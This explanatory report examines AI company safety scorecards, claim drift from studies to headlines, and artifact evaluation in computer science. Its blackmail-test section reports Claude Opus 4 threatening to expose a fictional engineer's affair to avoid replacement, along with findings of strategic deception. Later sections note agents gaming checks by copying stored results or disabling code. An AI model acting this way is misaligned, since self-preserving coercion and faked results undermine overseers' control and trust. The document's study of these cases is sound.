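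Disclosure still matters a great deal. The institute sent every company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, and all five rank above the four companies that didn't. Answering is itself one of the 37 indicators, but it probably affects scores more by giving reviewers information they would otherwise lack, such as answers to the 16 questions about whistleblowing policies.

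xAI's case shows why this complicates comparisons between editions. The previous edition covered eight companies, and five of them answered the survey, according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. xAI had answered in earlier editions but didn't in 2026, when it fell from fourth place to seventh. Some of the drop may reflect missing answers and not worse practices. One of the seven reviewers was also new, which can shift an average without any change at the companies.

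Companies that care about safety may be more willing to answer questions about it, so answering the survey may not account for the whole gap in scores between companies that answered and those that didn't. Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87 without answering, nearly the same as Z.ai, which answered and scored 0.88.

Four companies appear on all four scorecards:

| Company | Transparency index | White House commitments | Safety frameworks | AI Safety Index |
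|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 of 100 | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 35 of 100 | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 41 of 100 | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 31 of 100 | 67% | 21% | D+ |

The scorecards rank companies similarly but score them at very different levels. OpenAI gets 83% on one and 33% on another, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows what the scorers counted. The similar rankings are weaker confirmation than they seem, because the scorecards aren't independent. They draw on many of the same company documents, two researchers worked on both the transparency index and the White House study, and the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its domain on safety frameworks.

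### Objections and replies

A company that takes precautions without publishing them can get the same score as one that takes none. This is a problem for the White House study, since the companies promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments, but not for the transparency index, which is supposed to measure publication. Wang and colleagues reply that companies that make public promises should be willing to show publicly how they keep them, and that using only companies' own documents is fairer because companies then control their own scores. That is a good reason to want disclosure, but their argument also implies that the scores depend on what companies choose to publish.

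Findings on model weight protection show how much the difference between practice and disclosure can matter. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing adequate on the subject by the end of 2024. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 companies had disclosed security measures, and they attribute the difference partly to new disclosures prompted by their index. The two studies cover different sets of companies, but it seems unlikely that so many companies only started protecting their weights in 2025.

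The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that when it grades companies, it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It tries to choose indicators on which companies disclose enough to be compared. This choice makes the grades more meaningful but leaves out important practices that companies rarely discuss, such as how much they spend on protecting model weights.

A related objection is that companies can raise their scores by putting more effort into the scorecard. In the transparency index, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. IBM followed the format of the researchers' example answers in almost every disclosure and scored 95. Wan and colleagues agree that effort affects scores considerably, but point out that writing a report makes new information public, which is the index's purpose.

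There is also evidence that effort isn't the whole explanation. Six indicators require something that is public anyway, such as downloadable weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the one in the full index, but it suggests that the companies that took part were probably more open to begin with. Six indicators are too few to show how much more open they were.

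Weights are also judgments, and the scorers don't deny it. The Future of Life Institute describes a tension between letting experts use their discretion and treating all companies consistently. Wang and colleagues publish their individual scores so that anyone who prefers other weights can recalculate the totals.

The hardest objection to answer is that a company may not follow its published policy. xAI promised in its safety framework to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would have contained those results. Stelling and colleagues mention this case, but they rate frameworks at face value, so a company can get credit for promises it breaks. They also check only whether a framework describes a process, so a company can score well with a threshold too high to catch anything.

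They reply that nobody outside can tell the difference without independent audits. They suggest that California's SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million for companies that violate their own frameworks, may bring conduct closer to policy. Until then, a rating like this can show at most that a company has made a promise and how specific the promise is.

### What a reader needs to check a score

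Scores for individual items are the most useful thing a scorer can publish. Wang and colleagues give a reason and a reference for each of their 480 scores, and Stelling and colleagues quote the relevant passage for each of their 780. Anyone who thinks a company deserved a higher score can look up the item and dispute it. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and the companies' survey answers in full, so readers can dispute the evidence. But it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how a reviewer got from the evidence to a grade.

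The evidence also has to stay available. Wang and colleagues note that companies often remove documents from their websites, so a link may be dead by the time somebody checks it. Scorers could avoid this problem by linking to a dated, archived copy of every page they cite, as the Future of Life Institute does for the leaderboard it used to choose companies.

Records of companies' rebuttals matter because rebuttals can change scores substantially. AI21 Labs gained 19 points in the transparency index's response stage, more than the 11-point gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's final scores. A good record would show the draft score, the company's argument and the final score for each indicator, so readers could see whether a company gained points by providing new information or by persisting.

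Scorers should disclose their conflicts of interest. Wan and colleagues disclose that the Stanford center that runs the index has partnerships with Google and with IBM, which ranked first in the index, and that one of the lead researchers took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores. They state that neither the partnerships nor the job affected the results. SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, an Emirati company, and then ranked it third of 12, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. G42 may have ranked high only because SaferAI knows what a good framework contains and helped it write one, but SaferAI also set the criteria for a good framework. Without the governance section, where it scored 38%, G42 would rank fifth.

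## How do claims change between the study, the blog post and the headline?

Claim drift is a change in what people take a finding to show as it passes from the data to a paper, a company's post, a news story or a summary. Somebody shortens the finding at each step, and the easiest words to cut are the ones that limit it, such as the name of the model or the number of companies. As a result, the last version can be wrong even if nobody lied.

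### From the methods section to the abstract

Many claims change before a journalist sees them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that test language models on applied tasks, such as diagnosing patients or writing code. Among other things, it checked whether each abstract drew its conclusion about the models tested or about "AI" in general.

They searched OpenAlex, a catalog of research publications, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT", and found 112,303 candidates. They then used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that tested a named model and reported a quantitative result. The search probably missed many relevant papers, since a check on two OpenAlex topics suggested that it had found about 60% of them.

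An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, with a 95% interval from 47.3% to 57.9%. The classifier's raw figure was about 42%, and correcting for its errors raised the estimate. The correction depends on 231 abstracts that two people labeled by hand. With only one person's labels, the estimate is 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on whose labels are used. The share seems to be growing. Among the hand-labeled abstracts, it was 42.4% for papers from 2022 to 2024 and 59.9% for papers from 2025 and 2026.

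In an example invented for the audit, a clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, without reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract concludes that LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper prints "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads either could reasonably conclude that no AI can diagnose patients, although the study tested only one weak configuration.

A reader who goes back to the paper often can't find out what the researchers tested. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering, and it can change the results a lot. Only 2.2% of 1,044 abstracts about models with such a mode stated whether it was on. Abstracts are short, but only 21.2% of 524 full texts stated it, and only 18.4% of all the full texts gave the date of the tests. The audit obtained machine-readable full texts for only about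 a quarter of its papers, so the two full-text percentages may not hold for the rest.

The audit also used an index of model capabilities from the research group Epoch AI to measure how far the tested models were behind the best one available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That figure depends heavily on a guess about when the tests were run. Most papers don't give the date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that those tests took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor give both numbers in their abstract.

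The audit found no evidence that skeptics choose weak models in order to report that AI fails. The models tested in papers with negative conclusions weren't measurably further behind the frontier than those in papers with positive ones.

Citing the audit as showing that half of AI papers misrepresent their results would be an overclaim. A study that tests twenty of the best models can justify a conclusion about AI in general, but the audit doesn't separate such studies from studies of one old model. The audit's title makes this misreading more likely because it contains the phrase "Capability Misrepresentation". A footnote to the title explains that "misrepresentation" doesn't imply bad faith, but most people who cite the paper will copy the title without the footnote.

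Gringras and Salahshoor themselves also repeat a claim that changed as it was passed on. They cite the fall in the Foundation Model Transparency Index's average score from 58 to 40 as evidence that reporting isn't keeping up with AI. They took the two averages from Stanford's annual AI Index, which had taken them from the transparency index. The averages are correct, but most of the fall came from a change in the set of companies, and that information was lost along the way.

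### A checklist for authors

The audit proposes a checklist of 13 items, called VERSIO-AI, for papers that test a language model.

| Part | What the authors should report |
|---|---|
| Identifying the model | Exact model version; provider and means of access; dates of the tests |
| Context | Why they chose this model over its stronger or weaker siblings; what level of AI the paper claims to describe; what they compared the model with |
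| Configuration | Whether reasoning was on; how much reasoning effort; tools and search; any surrounding software, such as an agent framework; prompting strategy |
| Interpretation | Sampling settings and number of runs; whether the conclusions match the evidence |

Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject papers that leave out any of three minimum items: the exact model version, the level of AI the paper claims to describe (which has to fit the model tested) and, where it applies, whether reasoning was on. Reporting these takes about two sentences. A separate specification of the checklist sets a different minimum, the version and the test date, and they acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two.

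These two sentences would go in the methods section, where they would help anyone who wants to repeat or reanalyze a study. They would help the doctor in the example less, because that doctor reads only the abstract. Authors who report the reasoning mode in the paper mostly leave it out of the abstract, so a rule about the abstract's wording would probably do more to keep claims from drifting.

Software may be able to flag overclaiming. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extracted 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine learning papers. Eight language models rated how far each claim went beyond the paper's evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two people with PhD-level training rated 30 claims each, and their agreement with the models was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. That is probably good enough to point an author to sentences worth rereading, but the human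 check was too small to justify using the ratings to rank papers or accuse anyone.

### When AI does the research

Language models now also run experiments and write papers about them, and their claims can differ from what happened in the experiment. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system that proposed an addition to an existing model but built a replacement for it. Any results then come from the replacement, so a paper that attributes them to the addition is wrong even if all its numbers are correct.

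They define a claim drift rate for such systems. Auditors take the core claims a system presents as supported and compare each one with the sources, code and experiments behind it. A claim is drifted if these contradict it, and unverifiable if the records are too thin to decide. The formula is:

claim drift rate = (drifted claims + unverifiable claims) ÷ all claims checked

Wang and colleagues audited their own system, XCIENTIST, and three rivals on three research tasks, using three kinds of check for each task. XCIENTIST had the lowest rate in all nine comparisons. Its rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%, and the rivals' ranged from 10% to 100%.

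The claim drift rate counts unverifiable claims as well as confirmed mismatches, so its name overstates what it measures. One rival, InternAgent-1.5, had a rate of 100% on a check of 16 claims, but all 16 were unverifiable and none was a confirmed mismatch. Adding up the published counts gives 3 confirmed mismatches in 362 checks for XCIENTIST and 14 in 344 for the rivals, with 26 unverifiable claims for XCIENTIST and 172 for the rivals. So the audit mainly found that XCIENTIST keeps better records. That is useful, but its developers designed the system to keep exactly the records their audit looks for. They publish the two counts separately and acknowledge that most of the difference comes from unverifiable claims.

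### The 95% of AI pilots that failed

The best-known number about companies' use of AI came from Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab that builds infrastructure for AI agents. For *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) interviewed people from 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed over 300 public AI projects. Their chart shows that 60% of organizations had looked into custom AI tools (tools for a specific task, rather than general chatbots like ChatGPT), 20% had piloted one, and 5% had successfully implemented one.

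By these figures, 80% of organizations never piloted a custom tool, so they can't have had a failed pilot. Of the 20% that did, a quarter succeeded (5% of all organizations). The success rate for individual pilots may be different, since some organizations probably ran several.

Sheryl Estrada covered the study for Fortune in August 2025, under a headline that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The error isn't only hers. Challapally and colleagues write in their summary that just 5% of integrated AI pilots are "extracting millions in value", and elsewhere they refer to a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions". Trade publications quoted the summary too, and changed the unit again. Redmond Channel Partner's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025) made it a share of investments, as did Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business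 Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025). The 5% has had at least six meanings:

| Where | 5% of what | What the 5% achieved |
|---|---|---|
| The study's chart | Organizations | A custom tool with a marked, lasting effect on productivity or profit, according to users or executives |
| The study's summary | Organizations | Any return at all (the other 95% got "zero return") |
| The study's summary, next lines | Integrated AI pilots | Millions in value |
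| The study's list of myths | Large companies | AI tools integrated into their work at scale |
| Estrada's article | AI pilot programs | Rapid revenue growth |
| Redmond Channel Partner's headline | AI investments | A return on the investment |

Only the first is close to what the researchers asked about, and even that isn't entirely clear, because the study defines success in two ways. Next to the chart, success means that users or executives noticed a marked and lasting effect. In the appendix, it means deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable targets. A company could easily meet one definition and not the other. The appendix also warns that six months may be too short to judge complex projects, so some projects counted as failures may have been unfinished.

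The chart also shows that 40% of organizations had successfully implemented general chatbots. That contradicts the claim that 95% got zero return, unless a successful chatbot is assumed to be worth nothing. According to the study, chatbots mainly improve individual productivity, not profit. A day after Estrada's article, Fortune (2025) reported another finding from the study, that workers at more than 90% of companies use personal chatbot accounts for work, but that number never became as famous.

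Estrada changed other details. Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, describes 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, which is almost three times as many interviews and more than twice as many survey responses as the study reports. The numbers may come from a draft or from her interview with Challapally, the lead author. They were still in the article in May 2026. She also writes that more than half of generative AI budgets go to sales and marketing. The researchers had asked executives to divide a hypothetical $100 among departments, so nobody measured actual budgets. (They give the result as about 50% in some places and about 70% in another.)

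She writes that AI tools succeed about 67% of the time when companies buy them from vendors, and "only one-third as often" when they build their own. That would be about 22%, but the study's figure for building is 33%, or about half as often.

The study's own version is doubtful too, because the table with these figures labels them as percentages of deployments, and they add up to 99%. The researchers also acknowledge that they lack precise data on the number of projects. So 66% and 33% may be the shares of successful deployments that companies bought and built, rather than success rates. If they are success rates, at least 33% of the projects succeeded, which contradicts both the 5% and the 25%.

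### How much can 52 interviews show?

Rob Wiblin, of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, published a detailed criticism of the study in 2026. He infers that the 5% came from the 52 interviews, which would make it two or three organizations. If it was three, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 16%. That range accounts only for chance and not for bias in who agreed to talk, which the researchers list as a limitation. They write that they calculated confidence intervals "where applicable", but they don't print any.

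The corrected figure of 25% is no more certain. It rests on about ten organizations (20% of 52), and three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%. Wiblin also changes the claim when he concludes that a quarter of custom AI applications "rapidly turn a profit". An organization counted as a success if people there noticed an effect on productivity, whether or not the application made money.

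He also objects that the study wasn't public when the story spread, because the link led to a form for requesting a copy. Some journalists must have had a copy, since Virtualization Review quoted the study a day after Estrada's article. But they quoted the summary, which already contained the mistake, and readers without a copy couldn't see the chart.

The authors had an interest in the result. They conclude that companies need AI agents that remember and learn, and name NANDA as part of the infrastructure for such agents. According to Wiblin, all four work on AI agents, including one at Microsoft and one at a startup. They state in the report that the views are their own, but don't disclose these interests. The only named reviewer is one of the authors. None of this makes the numbers wrong, and the authors list several of the study's weaknesses. But most readers who saw "MIT" in the headline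 probably expected an academic study that independent experts had reviewed.

The conclusion that few companies have profited from AI may still be roughly right for that period, but Yotzov and colleagues' much larger survey of executives is a better source for it.

### A blackmail test becomes a headline

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. In one group of tests, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, and in one version of the test it did so in 84% of runs.

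The system card contains several qualifiers that readers need to interpret this number:

- The company, the engineer and the affair were fictional.
- The instructions told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.
- Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement.
- The model strongly preferred ethical means of staying in use, such as emailing pleas to decision makers.
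- The 84% is for the version in which the new system is more capable and shares the model's values. Anthropic reports a higher rate, without a number, when the new system doesn't share them.

Anthropic also writes that such behavior was hard to elicit and didn't seem to affect the model in more ordinary situations. The company doesn't report how many runs the 84% is based on.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* presents a fictional scenario as a real event. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* included the 84% blackmail rate in its headline but didn't mention that the scenario was fictional. The headline also quoted a finding by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that the model engages in strategic deception more than any other it had studied. Apollo had tested an early version, which followed harmful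 instructions too readily. Anthropic changed the model afterwards and believed that the final version behaved roughly like other released models in such tests, though it hadn't rerun Apollo's tests.

Other outlets were more accurate. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) claims only an ability, which the test supports, and the article mentions that the emails were fictional. Fortune (2025) wrote in the first line of its summary that the model often turned to blackmail "in a fictional test". Those four words prevent most of the misunderstanding, so lack of space is a weak reason to leave them out.

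Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, worried that such headlines would penalize Anthropic for its openness and lead other companies to disclose less. This is a real harm of claim drift in safety reporting, because a company can avoid headlines about blackmail by not publishing tests like this one.

### Did Anthropic engineer the result?

Critics objected that Anthropic had engineered the scenario to produce blackmail. Anthropic did design it that way, and the system card describes how. The objection is valid against anyone who reads the 84% figure as the chance that Claude will blackmail its user. The test can't provide that rate, because nobody knows how often a deployed model faces a similar situation.

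The objection is weaker against the claim that the model was willing to blackmail someone under pressure. Engineers also test bridges with loads that rarely occur, and developers have good reason to look for bad behavior before users find it. How much the test shows depends partly on whether the model would act the same way if it believed the situation was real.

Anthropic's later research partly supports both sides. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that gaps in Anthropic's safety training were largely responsible for the behavior. Most of that training consisted of ordinary chats, without tools that let the model act on its own. The researchers think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. This helps the critics, because a model continuing a story isn't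 quite the same as a model plotting to save itself. But the model had the same training gap when it used tools in real work, where acting out a story can cause harm.

Anthropic then shortened the explanation for the public. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company wrote on X that it believed the original cause was "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". The technical post also gives such text as the probable source of the behavior, but it puts most of the responsibility on the safety training that failed to replace that behavior. Someone who read only the X post would blame the internet text rather than Anthropic's training.

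heise online adds that the problem is now considered solved, because every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the test. Kutasov and colleagues are more careful. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those it had trained on. The researchers warn that training on the test in this way can hide a problem without removing it. They trust their later methods more because these also improved behavior in situations that looked nothing like the training examples.

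### Who exaggerates?

Much of the exaggeration that scientists often blame on journalists comes from press releases. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories, looking for three kinds of exaggeration.

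| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated, if the press release did | News stories that exaggerated, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

News stories rarely exaggerated when the press release hadn't. The study by Sumner and colleagues was observational, so it doesn't prove that press releases caused the exaggeration, and some findings may tempt everyone who writes about them to exaggerate. But journalists under time pressure rely on press releases, so the press releases are the most plausible cause. The study also found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage, which suggests that universities wouldn't lose much coverage if they stopped exaggerating.

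The study measured exaggeration against the published paper, so it didn't count exaggeration in the paper itself. If half of abstracts about language models generalize to all AI, a press release can match its paper and still overclaim. Scientists write the abstract and usually see the press release before it goes out, so they can prevent much of the overclaiming.

AI-written summaries are a newer source of overgeneralization. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a summary as overgeneralizing if its conclusion was broader than the original's, for example if "the treatment worked in these patients" became "the treatment works". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, while the Claude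 models did so least.

The models were about twice as likely to overgeneralize when the prompt told them to avoid inaccuracies as when it only asked for a summary. The reason is unclear, but a request for accuracy may make a model sound more authoritative, and confident science writing often uses general statements in the present tense. A journalist or policy adviser who adds "be accurate" to a prompt shouldn't assume that it helps.

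Newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones, but all the models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries by human experts, and describe the models as nearly five times more likely to overgeneralize. That number is an odds ratio of 4.85, which means roughly "five times more likely" only if overgeneralization is rare. If human experts overgeneralized in 20% of summaries, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean the models did so in about 55%, less than three times as often. Repeating "five times" without the odds ratio probably exaggerates the finding.

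### What an author controls

Authors can't stop others from shortening their findings, but they can write findings that stay accurate when shortened. The most useful way to do this is to put a number and its main limits in the same sentence, so that anyone who quotes the sentence also quotes the limits. The system card says that the scenario was fictional and that the model had no other way to avoid being replaced, but the sentence with the 84% figure mentions neither, and the second limit comes a paragraph later. Anthropic could have written: "In a fictional scenario that left it no other way to avoid being replaced, Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in 84% of runs."

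If Wiblin is right about where the number came from, Project NANDA could have written, "Of the 52 organizations we interviewed, about 5% reported lasting benefits from a custom AI tool, and 80% had never piloted one." This is duller than the sentence about a 95% failure rate and would probably have received less attention, which may be why authors don't write like this more often. The sentence that states the scope should be in the abstract and the press release, with as much of it as possible in the title, because many people read nothing else. A journalist or a language model can still cut half of it, but anyone who compares the two versions will see the cut.

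A comparison like that requires a public report, so researchers should publish the full document, with its methods, before they give interviews or send out a press release. If Project NANDA had done so, any reader could have divided 5 by 20 on the first day. Giving journalists the report early under an embargo, in which they agree to publish later, would also give them time to call outside experts. Publishing first doesn't guarantee careful coverage, since Anthropic's system card was public when the blackmail headlines appeared. But having the card public did allow Goldman and others to correct the impression within days.

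Authors also need a place to record corrections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 begins with a dated changelog that quotes the wrong phrase, gives the right one and names the section. The mistake was small (a one-million-token limit that should have been an unlimited budget), but the format would also work for a serious one. Gringras and Salahshoor list the main changes to their original plan in the paper, but share the full list of smaller ones only on request. A public list is better because people who find an old version of a number can check it without writing to the authors.

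## What does artifact evaluation check?

Artifact evaluation checks whether people other than the authors can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. Computer science conferences run it with volunteers, usually after accepting the paper. It can catch a wrong number or a claim with no experiment behind it. But nobody asks the evaluators to judge whether the abstract claims more than the experiments support, so a paper can pass and still overclaim.

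### Origin and scale

According to D'Elia and colleagues, the database conference SIGMOD introduced "experimental repeatability requirements" in 2008, and the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE ran the first process called artifact evaluation in 2011. *A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations* (Winter, Timperley and colleagues, 2022) dates the first badge in programming language research to 2013. The security conferences ACSAC and WiSec followed in 2017, and USENIX Security, one of the top four security conferences, in 2020.

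ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security* counts 2,170 evaluated artifacts at eight security venues since 2017. Participation grew fastest in 2025, when USENIX Security started requiring authors to share their artifacts. The statistics page *USENIX Security* shows a rise from 142 evaluated artifacts in 2024 to 394 in 2025. "Results Reproduced" badges rose only from 99 to 150, so the share of artifacts with that badge fell from 70% to 38%. This drop doesn't show that the research got worse, because until 2024 only volunteers submitted artifacts, and authors who expect to pass are more likely to volunteer.

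### From acceptance to badge

Under the 2026 rules of both USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), authors submit their artifacts after the conference accepts their paper. This is voluntary under IEEE S&P's *Artifact Evaluation Process*. USENIX Security withdraws its acceptance if the authors don't make the promised artifacts permanently public. Authors who can't share something have to explain why when they first submit the paper, and the reviewers can reject the explanation.

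For the more demanding badges, USENIX Security's *Submission instructions* require an appendix, ideally of no more than three pages. In it, authors describe the necessary hardware and software, list the paper's major claims, and explain how to reproduce each one. They also estimate how much human and computing time each experiment takes. IEEE S&P limits experiments to one day, but authors can propose a smaller version of a longer experiment if they justify it.

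Evaluators then "kick the tires" by checking that they can open the artifact, build it and run a minimal example. After that, at least two evaluators work through the experiments. They can send the authors anonymous questions through the submission website, and the authors can fix problems during the evaluation. USENIX Security sets aside about four weeks for this. A badge therefore applies to the artifact with any fixes made in response to the evaluators.

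| Badge | What evaluators have established | What they haven't |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The artifact is in permanent public storage, such as Zenodo (GitHub doesn't count) | Whether it works |
| Functional | It runs on machines other than the authors' and fits the paper | Whether it gives the paper's results |
| Results Reproduced | They obtained the main results with it, within some tolerance | Whether the results justify the paper's wording |

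Winter and colleagues note a dispute over whether the last badge should require an independent study, because evaluators mostly rerun what a paper's authors gave them.

The timing also limits what evaluators can change. In USENIX Security's first 2026 cycle, authors had to hand in their final papers on 15 January, and the conference announced the functional and reproduced badges on 11 March. Evaluators could withhold a badge if they couldn't confirm a claim, but the claim was already in the final paper. EuroSys, a large computer systems conference, does decide on badges before the final version is due, but in recent editions only by two to four days.

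### Tying each claim to an experiment

The claim list is the part of the process most directly relevant to overclaiming, because authors have to write down what they claim and which experiment supports it, and then somebody else runs the experiment. Permanent storage and working code make it easier for others to find an overclaim later, but they don't test any statement in the paper.

Suppose Censys had submitted its count of exposed Ollama servers to one of these conferences. One of its listed claims could be, "After we remove hosts with more than 45 services, 10,600 of 21,100 hosts remain." The matching experiment would be a script that applies the cutoff to a saved list of hosts, and evaluators would check that it returns 10,600. If Censys also wanted to claim that 10,600 people had left a server open by mistake, it would have no experiment to support that claim.

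This kind of check can catch errors. An evaluator who recalculated the averages in the study of companies' commitments to the White House would have noticed that the average for protecting model weights doesn't match the company scores.

An evaluator who confirmed the 10,600 figure would not have tested whether 45 services is a sensible cutoff, or whether the paper's title calls the hosts "AI deployments". IEEE S&P tells evaluators to judge an artifact relative to the paper, and asks authors to be especially clear where their listed claims differ from what the paper leads readers to expect. This helps, but authors can still list a careful claim in the appendix and print a bolder one in the abstract. Requiring authors to copy the claims word for word from the abstract would make the difference harder to miss.

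### Five years at EuroSys

D'Elia and colleagues, who chaired artifact evaluation at EuroSys from 2021 to 2025, say one of its weaknesses is that evaluators rarely communicate with the paper's reviewers. The reviewers know which results persuaded them to accept the paper, but the evaluators work from the authors' list of claims, and authors can leave a shaky result off that list. Evaluators usually test only some of the experiments, and the badge definition doesn't require them to validate every major claim.

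Several times, evaluators asked authors why they had left out a part of the paper that seemed important. The chairs could only mediate, since they didn't know the papers well enough to decide who was right. D'Elia and colleagues propose that reviewers list the claims and results they expect the artifact to support, and that the conference pass the list to the evaluators. This would take reviewers a few minutes per paper and make it much harder for authors to leave out their weakest claims.

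The criteria for badges are also vague. ACM's definition of the "Results Reproduced" badge refers to a paper's "main results" without explaining how to identify them. For the "Functional" badge, ACM expects an artifact to be complete, but many conferences, including EuroSys, accept a minimal working example. EuroSys turned the definitions into checklists, which its evaluators found helpful.

In *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote a detailed scoring guide based on ACM's policy and interviews with 20 people who had experience with artifacts. Two of the researchers then independently assessed 24 artifacts and agreed on the final badge for only 13. They interpreted several rules differently, such as whether "Functional" requires a full reproduction. After clarifying the rules, they assessed 60 other artifacts and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (agreement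 corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). Some of the improvement may come from practice, but the result suggests that clearer rules would remove much of the disagreement between evaluators.

Evaluators also have to judge how closely their results must match the paper's. Two runs of the same program on the same machine can give slightly different results, for example because room temperature affects processor speed, so evaluators can't require identical numbers. IEEE S&P asks for results "within an allowed tolerance" but doesn't set one. If a paper reports that a defense stops 40% of attacks and the evaluators measure 33%, they have confirmed that the defense helps but not that it stops 40%. Whether the paper gets the badge then depends on which of these they treat as the claim.

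The proportion of papers that count as reproducible depends on which badge is used. D'Elia and colleagues write in their introduction that "around 50%" of accepted EuroSys papers are considered reproducible. In their statistics, 58% of accepted papers got the "Available" badge, 48% the "Functional" badge and about 28% the "Results Reproduced" badge. The 50% figure is close to the share of papers with working code, not the share whose results somebody else obtained.

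The 72% of papers without a "Results Reproduced" badge did not all fail evaluation. About 42% of papers submitted no artifact, and many of the others didn't apply for that badge. Excluding 2023, an unusual year, about three-quarters of the papers that applied got it. An artifact with a badge may still not work for the next person who tries it. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) found problems with the artifacts of half of 16 papers that had a "Reusable" badge.

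### Language models as evaluators

Artifact evaluation takes a lot of work. In 2025, for example, EuroSys had 98 committee members for 45 submissions. Researchers are trying to automate parts of the process to reduce this workload.

Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, built a tool that predicts from a paper and its instructions whether the code will run, and then tries to run it. They compared its results on 126 security artifacts with those of an earlier manual audit and report an accuracy of 72%. But 93 of the 126 artifacts didn't run in the manual audit, so classifying every artifact as not running would have been right 74% of the time. The tool correctly identified 9 of the 33 artifacts that ran in the audit, and 11 of the 20 it classified as running had not run.

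The screening step, meant to save work by rejecting hopeless papers, rejected only 6 of 130, and the code for 3 of those ran. In one trial, the tool suggested disabling an entire program so that it would run without errors. Heye and colleagues used two small, old models, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-4o mini, so current models may do much better.

Wu and colleagues had more success with ArtifactCopilot, an agent that works through their clarified scoring guide in a fixed order. It chose the same badge as human reviewers for 71% of 60 software engineering artifacts. Agents given only ACM's official policy matched the reviewers on 31% to 49%, and always choosing the most common outcome would have matched on 35%. Part of ArtifactCopilot's advantage comes from using the same scoring guide as the human reviewers, which those agents did not have.

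Nearly all the artifacts that ArtifactCopilot rated functional were also functional according to human reviewers, but it missed 29% of the artifacts that the reviewers considered functional. It gave the same badge in all three runs for only 32 of the 60 artifacts. It is therefore more useful for gathering evidence for a human evaluator than for awarding badges.

Agents can also get the right numbers without reproducing anything. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) describes Artisan, an agent that writes a script to regenerate a table from a paper's artifact. It succeeded for 44 of 60 tables. The artifacts were easier to run than most, because Baek and Pradel started with 114 papers and excluded those that needed special hardware, commercial services or more than eight hours. Artisan uses a second language model to check how each script gets its numbers.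 When Baek and Pradel removed this check, 21 of the 60 scripts copied results already stored in the artifact.

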